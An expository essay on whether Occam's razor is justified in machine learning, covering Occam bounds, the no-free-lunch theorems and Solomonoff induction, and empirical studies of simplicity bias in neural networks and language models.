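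A learner restricted to an odd set of rules has no such method. Keinath-Esmail and Louis imagine one, much like Shalizi's, that considers only rules whose serial numbers come from an obscure formula involving Ramanujan primes. The learner does very well if the true rule is in this set, but only someone who already knew it was there would think of building such a learner.

They concede that length is just a convenient choice, and that another quantity with a lowest value could replace it. But the quantity must also leave only finitely many rules at each stage. Shalizi asks why choosing the simplest theory should lead to the truth better than choosing the one whose statement contains the fewest letter *e*'s. A search in that order would never get past its first stage, because infinitely many statements have no *e*. Someone could instead scramble every rule with the same coin tosses, as in the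 earlier example of the 128 strings, and rank each result by the length of the rule it came from. This order also starts at zero, has finitely many rules at each stage and eventually reaches every rule, but it reaches some very complicated rules early and most simple ones extremely late.

Although Keinath-Esmail and Louis reject much of Herrmann's argument, they agree with his conclusion that Occam algorithms give no reason to believe simple hypotheses are more likely to be right. They recommend these algorithms only as a practical method for someone who knows little about the problem. They call the philosophical passages in the 1987 paper by Blumer and his three colleagues "decorative prose", and doubt that the four meant much by them. In 1992 one of the four, Manfred Warmuth, co-wrote a paper that described Occam algorithms as using a "small" class of hypotheses and didn't mention simplicity.

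Louis concedes this even though he co-wrote the study in which Mingard and colleagues argue that neural networks owe much of their success to a simplicity bias. In that study, they also accept that the 1987 theorem is sound but gives no reason to prefer simple hypotheses when complex ones fit equally well.

### A partial converse

Herrmann thought the theorem would be more impressive if it also worked in reverse, so that every class of rules with an efficient learner also had an Occam algorithm. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt had already proved this in 1990 for classes whose rules can include lists of exceptions, as Keinath-Esmail (2023) recounts in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*.

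The idea is to make a learner compress its own training data. Suppose there are 10,000 examples with inputs of 20 bits each. The learner draws from these examples at random, as if they were the whole population, and returns a hypothesis that gets at most 1 percent of them wrong. It then lists the mistakes, at most 100, as exceptions. The list takes about 2,000 bits, so if the original hypothesis is short, the two together reproduce all 10,000 labels using far fewer than 10,000 bits.

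For such classes, then, efficient learning is possible exactly when compression is. This is a better argument for simplicity than the original theorem, because it rules out an efficient learner succeeding on a class where no Occam algorithm could. But Keinath-Esmail and Louis still don't think it justifies the razor, because it proves only that an Occam algorithm exists for the class. Another learner might do just as well or better.

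### Changing the language

Herrmann and Webb both object that the length of a rule depends on the language. Anyone can design a language in which a chosen rule takes a single bit. In that language, "1" stands for the chosen rule, and every other rule keeps its old description with a "0" in front, which makes it only one bit longer. If someone adopts this language before seeing the data, and the chosen rule then fits 10,000 examples perfectly, the Occam bound limits its test error to about 0.05 percent, even if the rule would fill a gigabyte in an ordinary language. The bound is valid for any language fixed in advance, so it can't be a reason to prefer one language to another. Webb, summarizing the philosopher Mario Bunge, adds that even if the world is simple, its simplicity need not correspond to short descriptions in the language a programmer happens to use.

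Li and colleagues offer their version of the theorem as an answer, since Kolmogorov complexity considers every way a program could represent a rule. But the result still depends on the choice of programming language. Wilson's point about short translators is reasonable for languages that people use, but it fails for the language described above, because a translator into an ordinary language would have to contain the gigabyte rule. Anyone who dismisses that language as unnatural needs a reason to think ordinary languages suit the data better, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

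### Choosing a small set that works

The critics are right that a guarantee doesn't require simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg responds by applying "simple" to classes of hypotheses instead of individual ones, which makes smallness a kind of simplicity.

But smallness doesn't explain good predictions either. Suppose a learner uses the 2¹⁰⁰ rules made by tossing coins to label 10,000 photographs as cats or dogs. A typical rule will get about half the labels wrong, and even the best will probably get about 44 percent wrong. A guarantee that its test error is within about 6 points of that is almost useless. An equally large set of short rules has the same guarantee, but it is useful only if one of those rules can tell cats from dogs.

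An explanation of why a learner succeeds must therefore explain why its small set contained a good rule. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that this takes some knowledge of the problem, because a preference for simple rules does no better than guessing when averaged over every possible true rule.

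## The objection from the no-free-lunch theorems

No preference among hypotheses does better than guessing on unseen inputs when its accuracy is averaged over every possible true rule. This is the best known of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which date from the 1990s. Critics of Occam's razor use them to argue that simplicity has no general connection with accuracy. Defenders mostly reply that nobody needs to learn every possible rule.

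### A case with four inputs

Suppose there are four possible inputs, and a learner has seen three of them, all labeled 0. Two hypotheses fit the data. The constant rule labels the fourth input 0, and the exception rule labels it 1. A learner that prefers simple rules picks the constant rule, and one with the opposite preference picks the exception rule.

If the two rules are equally probable, each learner is right half the time. But suppose the constant rule takes 2 bits to write and the exception takes 5, and the world produces each rule with a probability proportional to 2^(−bits). The weights are then 1/4 and 1/32, so the constant rule is 8 times as likely. If the odds were reversed, the two learners would swap accuracies.

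| How probable the two rules are | Accuracy of the simplicity-preferring learner | Accuracy of the opposite learner |
|---|---|---|
| Equally probable | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Constant rule favoured 8 to 1 | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| Exception favoured 8 to 1 | 1/9 | 8/9 |

The learners and the code are the same in every row, and only the world differs.

Larger cases work the same way. In the earlier example of 128 strings, 2⁶⁴ rules fit the 64 answers the learner has seen. Whatever it predicts for the other 64 strings, all its predictions are right under exactly one of these rules and all are wrong under exactly one. It gets at least 48 of the 64 right under about 1 in 26,000 of the rules, and at least 48 wrong under the same number. These counts are the same for every learner.

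### Averages over all rules

Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved a general version that holds for any learner, any finite set of inputs and any training set that leaves at least one input unseen. The learner's *off-training-set error*, its error rate on the unseen inputs, is exactly 1/2 when averaged with equal weight over all the ways of labelling the inputs 0 or 1.

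The proof starts by choosing any unseen input and sorting the possible rules into pairs that differ only on that input. Both rules in a pair produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same prediction for both, and it is right for one and wrong for the other. Schaffer measured performance as accuracy above chance, so the total over all rules is zero. He called this a conservation law because success on some rules is offset by equal failure on others.

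In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) extended the result to noisy labels and to learners that make random choices. He also applied it to *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between learners. Cross-validation holds back part of the training data, trains each learner on the rest, and picks the one with the lowest error on the held-back part. Practitioners often use it to decide how complicated a model should be. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the learner with the highest error instead. Averaged over all rules, the two methods do equally well on unseen inputs.

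This equality depends on scoring each prediction as right or wrong. Suppose instead that the penalty is the square of the distance between the prediction and the label. In the four-input case with equal weights, a learner that always predicts 1/2 incurs a penalty of 1/4 each time, while one that predicts 0 or 1 incurs 1/2 on average. Wolpert (1995) accepts that learners can differ in this way under such scoring. But the advantage in this example comes from predicting a value between the two labels, and preferring the constant rule doesn't provide it.

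Wolpert and Schaffer had both published related arguments earlier. In a 1990 paper, Wolpert showed that if a learner's guesses tend to improve as it sees more data, a form of Occam's razor follows. He counted a guess as simpler when more of the learner's possible settings lead to it. He also wrote that both the improvement and the razor depend on the kinds of problems our universe presents. In *Overfitting Avoidance as Bias* (1993), Schaffer argued that pruning a decision tree (cutting branches to make it smaller) is a bias like any other. It helps on some problems and hurts on others, so its success in experiments partly reflects which problems researchers chose.

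### A bad task for every learner

In their 2014 textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove a different theorem, which concerns the worst case instead of an average. For any learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is a task on which its expected error is at least 1/4, although another learner makes no errors on that task. Goldblum and colleagues point out that this error is measured over all inputs, including those in the training set.

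Suppose the 128 strings are equally likely and the learner sees 64 randomly drawn examples. At least 64 strings remain unseen. Averaged over all rules, the learner gets half of the unseen strings wrong, which is at least a quarter of all the strings, so its error must be at least a quarter for at least one rule. The other learner in the theorem can ignore its data and always return that rule.

Here the equal weights are only a step in the proof, so the conclusion doesn't depend on whether all rules are equally probable. But the conclusion is also weaker, because a learner that must fail on some task could still succeed on every task people care about. A learner that prefers short rules, for example, might fail only on tasks with long rules that nobody ever encounters.

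### Alignment between the learner and the world

Wolpert also has a result that holds for any weighting of the rules. According to Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, how well a learner generalizes depends on how "aligned" it is with the real world. The result compares two probability distributions. One is the true *posterior*, which gives the probability of each possible true rule f once the training data are known. The other gives the probability that the learner outputs each hypothesis h from the same data. For yes-or-no labels without noise, the expected error is

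Σₕ Σ_f P(h | data) · P(f | data) · error(h, f)

where error(h, f) is the probability that h and f disagree on an unseen input.

In the four-input case, let p be the probability that the fourth label is 0 and q the probability that the learner predicts 0. The formula then gives

accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose the correct label is 0 with probability p, and a learner predicts 0 with probability q. When p is 1/2, the learner's accuracy is 1/2 whatever q is, which is the no-free-lunch result. When p is 8/9, a learner that always predicts 0 is right about 89 percent of the time, while one that predicts 0 with probability 8/9 is right only about 80 percent of the time. A well-aligned learner therefore favors the probable rules and doesn't need to reproduce their probabilities.

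Description length doesn't appear in the formula, so it can matter only by affecting which hypotheses the learner outputs or which rules the world produces. This supports the view that simplicity makes no further difference once the match between the learner's bias and the data is fixed. Simplicity could still matter in practice, since a preference for short rules could be the reason a learner's bias matches the data well.

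Wolpert uses the same reasoning against the Bayesian argument for Occam's razor. He objects that comparing whole families of hypotheses involves an unstated assumption about individual rules. In the earlier example of ten photographs, giving the cutoff family and the flexible family equal weight gives each of the 11 cutoff patterns about 94 times the weight of any other pattern before anyone has seen a label. Wolpert also objects that weighting rules by the length of the programs that produce them assumes a particular prior.

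### Why the Occam bound still holds

The Occam bound applies to every data-generating distribution, including those where nothing can be learned. It is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because it limits only the gap between training error and test error, while the theorems concern the error on unseen inputs itself. The gap can be small even when the predictions are worthless, as in the earlier examples with coin-toss labels.

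The bound includes errors on all inputs, while the averaging theorems cover only errors on unseen ones, but this usually makes little difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, consider the roughly one trillion possible inputs with 40 yes-or-no features. If these are all equally likely and there are fewer than a million training examples, the two expected errors differ by less than about one in a million.

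A harder case is a short hypothesis that fits the training data perfectly. Wolpert argued in 1995 that low training error, low capacity and a large training set do not together imply that the error on unseen inputs is probably low. Suppose a rule of at most 100 bits fits the labels of 10,000 different inputs. With 99 percent confidence, the Occam bound limits its test error to about 0.7 percent. But if every way of labeling the inputs were equally probable beforehand, the rule would still get half of the unseen inputs wrong on average.

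Both statements are correct because the 99 percent refers to the chance of drawing a misleading training set, before anyone has seen the data. If all rules are equally probable, the chance that any rule of up to 100 bits fits 10,000 labels is less than 2¹⁰¹/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁹⁸⁹⁹. Such a fit would then be one of the rare failures the bound allows. Anyone who sees one and still assigns all rules equal prior probability has to regard it as an almost unimaginable coincidence.

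Most people would instead give up the equal weights. Someone who had assigned even a one-in-a-billion probability to a short rule having produced the labels would now be nearly certain that the labels seen so far did not arise by chance. But another rule gives the same 10,000 answers and the opposite answer everywhere else, and only a prior can favour the short rule over that one.

### Whether equal weights are neutral

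Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept Schaffer's law as mathematics but object that it adds up performance without regard to how probable each rule is. They argue that giving all rules the same weight, which can look like assuming nothing, is relevant only in a "uniformly random universe".

Under equal weights, every unseen label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the learner has already seen. Even after a thousand inputs labeled 0, the next label is as likely to be 1 as it was at the start. The mathematician George Boole made a similar point in 1854, in a passage that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote. He wrote that if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, past draws do not affect what to expect from future ones.

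Equal weights also lead to confident predictions. For 10,000 inputs, they give a probability of about 99.99 percent that between 48 and 52 percent of the labels are 1s. A person who knew nothing about the labels would have no grounds for such confidence.

Giving every rule equal weight makes learning impossible, but another uniform weighting gives equal weight to every possible number of 1s. With four inputs there can be zero, one, two, three or four 1s, so each number gets a weight of 1/5. Only the constant rule has no 1s, so it keeps the whole 1/5. Four rules have a single 1, so each of them, including the exception, gets 1/20. After three 0s, the constant rule is then ahead by 4 to 1, and the simplicity-preferring learner is right four times in five.

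Wolpert and the philosopher Gerhard Schurz debated these two weightings. Schurz (2023), in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, calls the equal weighting of rules "induction-hostile". Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, had attributed the other weighting to Schurz and objected that findings in statistical physics contradict it. Schurz replied that his account doesn't depend on any particular prior. But if experiments can provide evidence against one of these weightings, the choice between them is partly empirical, and neither simply expresses ignorance.

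In his 2020 chapter, Wolpert describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results about other distributions. He does not claim that the real world treats all rules alike. In 1996 he also averaged over priors and showed that, for any two learners, "as many" priors favour the first as favour the second. Merely denying that the world is uniform therefore does not support any particular learner.

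Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that "as many" again depends on equal weights, this time over priors instead of rules, so the original objection still applies. This is a good answer to the claim that all learners are equally good, but not to Wolpert's narrower point, which the four-input table illustrates. The second and third rows both describe non-uniform worlds, and they favour opposite learners.

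Rao and colleagues show that performance, weighted by how probable each rule is, adds up to zero only if the world has certain symmetries, and that there is no prior reason to expect those symmetries. Without them, some learners can do better than others, but not necessarily the ones that prefer simplicity, so the refutation is more limited than it may seem. Webb, who opposes the Occam thesis, accepts that real learning tasks differ from the set of all possible tasks in ways that make Schaffer's law inapplicable.

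The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Wolpert thinks people who use a learner must show that the world favours it before they can claim a formal justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert must first justify his equal weights, and they doubt that there is any objective probability distribution over learning tasks. Both demands are fair, because the claim that all learners are equally good depends on the equal weights, and the claim that simple rules usually predict better needs some evidence about the tasks people actually face.

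### Learning which learner to use

One way to get such evidence is to record which learners have succeeded on past tasks. Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost defended this approach, called *meta-learning*, in a 2005 paper on whether the no-free-lunch theorem is a "show-stopper". They distinguish the weak assumption that some learning tasks are more likely to arise than others from the strong assumption that we already know enough about the process that generates tasks for the knowledge to be useful. They think machine learning researchers already accept the weak assumption, and that experience with many tasks can supply some of the knowledge that the strong assumption requires.

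For example, suppose the simplicity-preferring learner was right about the fourth input in 90 of 100 past tasks. If each task is an independent draw from the same process, then by Hoeffding's inequality, a learner with a true success rate of 75 percent or less would have at most about a 1 percent chance of doing this well. The record is then good evidence that this learner will probably be right about the next task too.

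Liu and Guyon (2021), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*, study a more general version of this set-up, in which a system recommends one of finitely many learners for each new task and all the tasks come from a fixed distribution. They ask when these recommendations improve on simple strategies, such as choosing at random, even if the system knows the distribution perfectly. For instance, if the same learner were best on every task, there would be no reason to tailor the recommendation to the task.

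Wolpert objects that predicting which learner will win is itself a learning problem, so the theorems apply to it too. In his 2020 chapter he imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design competing algorithms. One forecaster predicts that whoever has won more often will keep winning, and another predicts that the results will reverse. If all possible sequences of results have equal weight, both forecasters do equally well on future contests.

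This is correct, but meta-learning assumes only that future tasks resemble past ones, which is more modest than assuming directly that simple rules are common. The record of past tasks could support a preference for simplicity or the opposite. Meta-learning also can't help with a task from a new process unless that process resembles the old one, because the record otherwise gives no information about the task.

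### Learners that take a bias as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond differently, arguing that the theorems concern learners that produce a hypothesis from data alone. Many standard methods also need a set of hypotheses or a prior. One such method picks the hypothesis in a supplied set that makes the fewest training errors. It can't produce anything without a set, so there is no point in asking whether the method alone suits the world.

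People can instead ask whether the method makes good use of the set of learners it receives. Suppose cross-validation trains 1,000 learners on half of 10,000 examples and picks the one that is most accurate on the other half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's formula guarantees that the chosen learner's expected error is at most about 2.6 percentage points higher than that of the best of the 1,000. Anti-cross-validation, which picks the least accurate learner, comes equally close to the worst. Both guarantees hold for every data-generating distribution.

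The guarantee is compatible with Wolpert's result that cross-validation and anti-cross-validation do equally well on average. When every rule has equal weight, all 1,000 learners have errors near 50 percent on a typical task, so it hardly matters which one a method picks. Given the 2.6-point guarantees, anti-cross-validation can do better only on tasks where the errors of the best and worst learners are within about five points of each other. Cross-validation can win by far more than that on other tasks, but its many small losses cancel these large wins in the average over all rules. Wolpert himself suggests that such an asymmetry might eventually provide a reason to prefer cross-validation.

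Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on philosophers such as Elliott Sober, who argued that every inference from experience requires some assumption, but that different inferences can require different ones. Someone who predicts the weather and someone who sorts photographs of animals can each rely on knowledge of their own subject. Neither has to believe that the whole universe is suited to learning, let alone that it is simple. The supplied hypotheses don't have to be simple either.

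Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this justifies the method and not the choice of set. Knowledge of the subject can support the choice, but that knowledge comes from earlier inferences, which relied on their own assumptions. They accept that this eventually leads back to the problem of induction that David Hume raised in the 18th century, and they don't claim to solve it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that their proposal works less well for neural networks. A large network can represent almost any rule, so the set of rules it can represent has hardly any bias. They suggest that the bias comes from training, which tends to reach compressible or flat solutions on the problems where deep learning succeeds. Nobody supplies this preference as a separate input, so the people who train a network can't state it in advance and defend it with what they know about the subject. They have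 to discover it by studying trained networks, and then find out why it suits the data.

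## The reply that real-world data are simple

Goldblum and colleagues accept that a preference for simple rules helps only if the rules behind the data tend to be simple. In a position paper for the ICML 2024 conference, they argue that most data people care about meet this condition and that neural networks are biased toward simple rules. On this view, the no-free-lunch theorems are correct but average over random labels that hardly ever occur in practice.

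### Random labels have no short description

The paper includes its own no-free-lunch theorem, based on Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose someone labels n inputs at random from C categories. Writing out the labels one by one takes n log₂ C bits. Almost no random labelling has a much shorter description, because there are far fewer short programs than labellings.

A short classifier that predicted the labels well would provide such a description. Anyone who has the inputs and the classifier can recover the labels from a list of corrections, in which a label with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. For random labels, the classifier and the corrections together must still take nearly n log₂ C bits, so a short classifier leaves almost the whole cost in the corrections. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier of K bits satisfies

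average correction per label ≥ log₂ C − (K + 2 log₂ K + log₂(1/δ) + c) / n

where c is a small constant that depends on the programming language.

Guessing takes log₂ C bits per label, or 1 bit for yes-or-no labels. If we ignore c and set δ to 0.01, a 1,000-bit classifier needs at least 0.90 bits per label on 10,000 random labels and at least 0.999 on a million. Any fixed-size classifier's advantage over guessing shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows.

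This theorem limits how well a classifier can fit labels it has already seen, whereas Wolpert and Schaffer proved results about unseen labels. The theorem is consistent with the experiment in which large networks memorized random labels, because fifty thousand random labels in ten categories take about 21 kilobytes, and a network with a million parameters has about 4 megabytes to store them.

The proof depends only on the number of programs, so the critics' point about small sets applies here too. Any set of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules fixed in advance would fit random labels just as badly, however long the rules were. The theorem also doesn't show that compressible labels are easy to learn. A short program can print the binary digits of π, but an ordinary classifier trained to predict them would probably do no better than it would on coin tosses.

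### Measuring the simplicity of real data

Goldblum and colleagues then show that real datasets are far from random. They ran a standard compression program on a collection of Amazon reviews and on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech. The reviews shrank to 393 megabytes, and the probability that random data would compress that well has more than a billion zeros after the decimal point. When they shuffled the data before compressing it, the reviews took up 837 megabytes, and the speech took up 9.69 gigabytes instead of 8.36. Much of the saving on the reviews therefore came from the order of the data, not from a wasteful file format.

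For labels, they used trained networks as the compressors. The total cost had three parts:

- the corrections to the network's predictions
- the network's parameters, which they compressed with the method of Lotfi and colleagues
- about 2.5 kilobytes of Python code for the network's design and the decoder.

Convolutional networks, a type designed for images, greatly compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The labels of the 50,000 training images take about 21 kilobytes for CIFAR-10 and 42 kilobytes for CIFAR-100 when written out directly. Ordinary networks also compressed the labels of most of the tabular datasets that the team took from OpenML, a public collection. The team first gave every category in a table the same number of examples, because otherwise a classifier that always predicted the most common label could have compressed the labels a lot without learning anything from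 the inputs.

Each bit saved roughly halves the chance that random labels would compress so well, so these results rule out random labels with near certainty. But any classifier that beats guessing, however big, will compress the labels if the dataset is large enough, so compression alone doesn't show that the labels are *very* simple. They may be, since the compression methods are far from optimal and give only upper limits on complexity. Researchers also tend to publish datasets whose labels somebody can predict. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure their observations hold for all datasets.

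### Image networks on tables

Goldblum and colleagues trained convolutional networks on data unrelated to images to show that one bias can suit many kinds of data. A convolutional network detects small local patterns and treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. The team turned each row of a table, such as a record of a flight that might be delayed, into a grey image with one pixel per feature. Neighbouring pixels in such an image have no special relationship, so the main assumption built into the network is wrong for these data.

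The networks predicted well anyway. The team also used the networks' compressed sizes to compute Occam bounds on test error, and these came close to the actual errors. They conclude that a preference for simple solutions almost entirely explains the networks' success.

This experiment is good evidence that a code designed without these tables in mind can still give useful guarantees for them. It is weaker evidence about which hypotheses networks tend to learn, because the compression method trains at most 2,000 numbers and so forces the network to have a short description. The results show that short hypotheses fit these tables, but an ordinary convolutional network that trained all its parameters might have learned a longer one. The experiment also had no comparison network with a weaker simplicity bias.

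### Language models, before and after training

The other experiments test the preference more directly, by measuring the probabilities a language model assigns to sequences. Goldblum and colleagues gave GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, number sequences generated by small arithmetic expressions. An expression could contain the number 2, the position i in the sequence, addition, multiplication and division rounded down to a whole number. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 for i = 0 to 3. They listed all expressions up to a fixed size and defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for an expression that produces it.

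The probability GPT-3 assigned to the first 30 digits of a sequence fell roughly exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose. This resembles a prior that halves a sequence's weight for each extra bit of complexity. Larger versions of the model gave simple sequences higher probabilities than smaller versions did.

The measure depends heavily on the chosen operations. No expression in this language produces the doubling sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., because powers of two eventually outgrow any expression with a fixed number of sums and products. A more serious problem is that GPT-3 had already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which presumably contains many more simple sequences than complicated ones, so its preference could come entirely from that data.

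To separate the network's design from its training, the team used GPT-2, a 2019 model, with random parameters and no training. They generated a million binary strings of length 10, each from a fresh set of random parameters. They measured a string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. At most 62 of the 1,024 possible strings have complexity 5 or less. The untrained models produced simple strings exponentially more often than complex ones, and they predicted the next digit of simple strings better than chance. By Wolpert's theorem, their average accuracy over all 1,024 strings was exactly one half, so they must have done worse than chance on some of the others.

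With strings of length 100, the untrained models' bias toward simplicity was tiny on average. Their strings had a mean complexity of about 98.00, compared with 98.36 for random strings. With 100,000 strings from each source, this difference is far too large to be chance. The bias may be stronger among the simplest strings than the average suggests. The whole difference could arise if about 4 in 1,000 of the models' strings were all zeros or all ones, which coin tosses would practically never produce. Trained GPT-2 models had means of 61, 48 and 46, and the largest model had the lowest. By this measure, nearly all of a trained model's simplicity bias came from its training data.

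Researchers have since studied related questions in other transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes small transformers trained on random sequences of different complexity. In some sequences, each symbol depended only on the one before it, and in others it depended on several earlier symbols. A rule that uses two earlier symbols can always imitate a rule that uses one, so both fit the simpler sequences. The trained models' predictions were still closest to the simpler rule on those sequences, and to the more complex rule when the sequence required it. This extends the finding to patterns that a model picks up while reading a sequence, although here too the preference could have come from training.

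The evidence for a built-in simplicity bias in neural networks is mixed. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) lists several studies of the bias, but also cites a 2025 paper by Nikankin and colleagues as an example of its absence, and proposes adding the bias explicitly to the training objective.

### One learner for small and large datasets

If most data are simple in a similar way, a single learner should work on many problems. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with GoogLeNet, a small image network that does well on small datasets, and two large transformers, ViT and Swin, that do better on ImageNet. They averaged the outputs of the small network and a large one, and added a penalty that favoured the small network unless the large one improved the fit.

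| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Swin | 74.7% | 64.2% | 83.6% |
| GoogLeNet and ViT | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |
| GoogLeNet and Swin | 93.8% | 75.4% | 83.2% |

Each combination came close to the better of its two networks on every dataset, falling about three points short at worst. This supports the advice to allow complicated hypotheses but prefer simple ones. But "simple" here means "representable by GoogLeNet", and the final step only learns how much weight to give each network. The team reports no combination that favours the large network instead, so the table doesn't show how much the direction of the preference matters.

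### Solomonoff's universal prior

A more ambitious proposal is to replace the equal weights of the no-free-lunch theorems with a prior that suits every kind of structure. Ray Solomonoff proposed one in the 1960s. Imagine giving a general-purpose computer a program made of coin tosses. Any particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ. Solomonoff's prior for a string x is the total probability of the programs whose output begins with x:

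M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out any program that merely adds bits to a shorter one already in it.

To predict the next digit, Solomonoff's method compares the prior for the string so far followed by 0 with the prior for the same string followed by 1. Suppose the string so far is a thousand zeros, a 10-bit program prints zeros forever, and the shortest program that prints a thousand zeros and then a one is 25 bits long. If we count only these two programs, another zero is 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times as likely as a one.

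If a 100-bit program prints the true sequence, the method gives the correct next digit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, even if the sequence goes on forever. Each time this happens, the prior of the sequence so far falls by at least half, and the prior of any opening stretch of the sequence is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) call the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems "misguided". They see Solomonoff's method as proof that general learning is possible if the world has some structure, and that we don't need to specify which kind.

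### What Lattimore and Hutter prove

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, apply this prior to classification. They first prove that if rules are drawn from a scaled version of Solomonoff's prior, some learner does better than guessing on unseen inputs. Their learner predicts 1 if all the training labels were 1. The rule "always 1" keeps at least a fixed share of the prior, however many inputs there are. If only a few inputs remain unseen, the combined share of the rules that give 1 on every training input but 0 on some unseen input shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For all other training data, the learner does at least as well as guessing.

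The gain can be tiny. If "always 1" had a share of one in a thousand, this argument would guarantee only an error of about 0.4995. Lattimore and Hutter themselves call the result "extremely weak".

Their main theorem is much stronger, and it doesn't assume any distribution over rules. It concerns a learner that picks the simplest labelling of all the inputs, seen and unseen, that agrees with the training labels. Suppose the true rule takes K bits, the learner sees m labels, and these cover a small share of a large and easily described set of inputs. Then the share of unseen inputs it gets wrong is at most roughly

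2K / m

With a 1,000-bit rule and 100,000 training labels, this is about 2 percent.

The proof depends on choosing the training inputs at random. The learner's rule and the true rule can disagree only on inputs left out of the training set. If they disagreed on many inputs, the two rules together would give a short description of which inputs were left out. A random selection has no short description, so they can't disagree on many. The learner's rule is no more complex than the true one, so describing both takes at most about 2K bits, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

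Lattimore and Hutter also give an example in which the training examples are not selected at random. The inputs are the 16 strings of four binary digits, and the label is the first digit. If the training set contains only the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. So a preference for simplicity can fail completely when the training examples are unrepresentative, even if the true rule is very simple.

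The theorem resembles the Occam bound, but it counts only errors on unseen inputs, which meets one of Wolpert's objections. It still gives no useful guarantee when the true rule is about as long as the list of labels. No computer can run the learner, so Lattimore and Hutter suggest using ordinary compression programs instead.

### Sterkenburg's objection

Solomonoff's prior favours sequences with short programs and leads to good predictions for anything a computer could generate. This seems to justify Occam's razor, but Sterkenburg (2016) argues in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that the good predictions don't come from the preference for simplicity.

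He relies on a 2013 theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter. It concerns weighted averages of the predictions of all processes whose probabilities a computer can approximate ever more closely from below. Each process has a positive weight, which a computer must be able to approximate in the same way. Every such average is Solomonoff's method for some choice of general-purpose computer, and every version of Solomonoff's method can be written as such an average.

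The guarantee follows from the weighted averaging alone. If the true process has weight w in the average, the method's total extra loss is at most −log₂ w bits, whether the process is simple or complicated. The same bound holds for a weighted average over any other list of processes that includes the true one. As Sterkenburg argues, the method therefore succeeds because it relies on the assumption that a computer could have generated the data.

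A defender could correctly reply that weights on an infinite list can't all be equal. Since they sum to at most one, only finitely many processes can have a weight above any given positive level, so most processes with long programs must have tiny weights. But this doesn't determine which processes get the large weights. Someone could give half the total weight to a process that takes a million bits to describe in Python, and by the theorem the result would still be a version of Solomonoff's method.

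In a later chapter, *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Sterkenburg also questions whether the method is a useful ideal for real learners. No computer can run it exactly, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 why no computable method could replace it. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence by always choosing as the next digit one that the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. A computer can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. Every actual learner therefore fails on some computable data and has to rely on assumptions about what data it will encounter.

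Some researchers describe existing systems as approximations to the ideal, as in the title of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025). Sterkenburg objects that this description fits any computable method, given a suitable general-purpose computer and suitable limits on its running time. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023), by the philosopher Sven Neth, presents a related difficulty. Defenders of Solomonoff prediction say that the choice of computer doesn't matter because different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations get around the prior's incomputability. But the approximations don't always converge, so the two replies are hard to combine.

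These are strong objections to a universal justification of the razor. They are much weaker against Goldblum and colleagues' argument from data, which requires only that ordinary compression methods work on ordinary datasets.

### A fact that could have been otherwise

The remaining claim, which is empirical, is that many real datasets have much shorter descriptions than random data, and that neural networks tend to find hypotheses that exploit this. Wilson, a co-author of the 2024 paper, uses this claim to explain why a single model can generalize well on many real-world problems.

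The claim that real-world data are simple does not depend only on the choice of language. Shuffling the Amazon reviews added more than 400 megabytes, far more than the size of a translator between ordinary programming languages. People who choose a language before looking at the data can also find that the data are complicated in it.

The claim could also have been false. If coin tosses scrambled every problem, as in the earlier example of the 128 strings, a preference for short rules would be useless. Logic and probability theory don't rule out such a world. The simplicity bias works in our world because of what our data happen to be like.

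Anyone who gives this reply concedes a good deal to the critics, who also hold that a learner succeeds because its bias matches the data. Simplicity then describes what the bias and the data have in common. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about the compression bounds, which are tight only if the models that fit the data are also compressible. But shared simplicity is a substantive answer to why one learner should match so many unrelated problems, which the critics' account leaves open.

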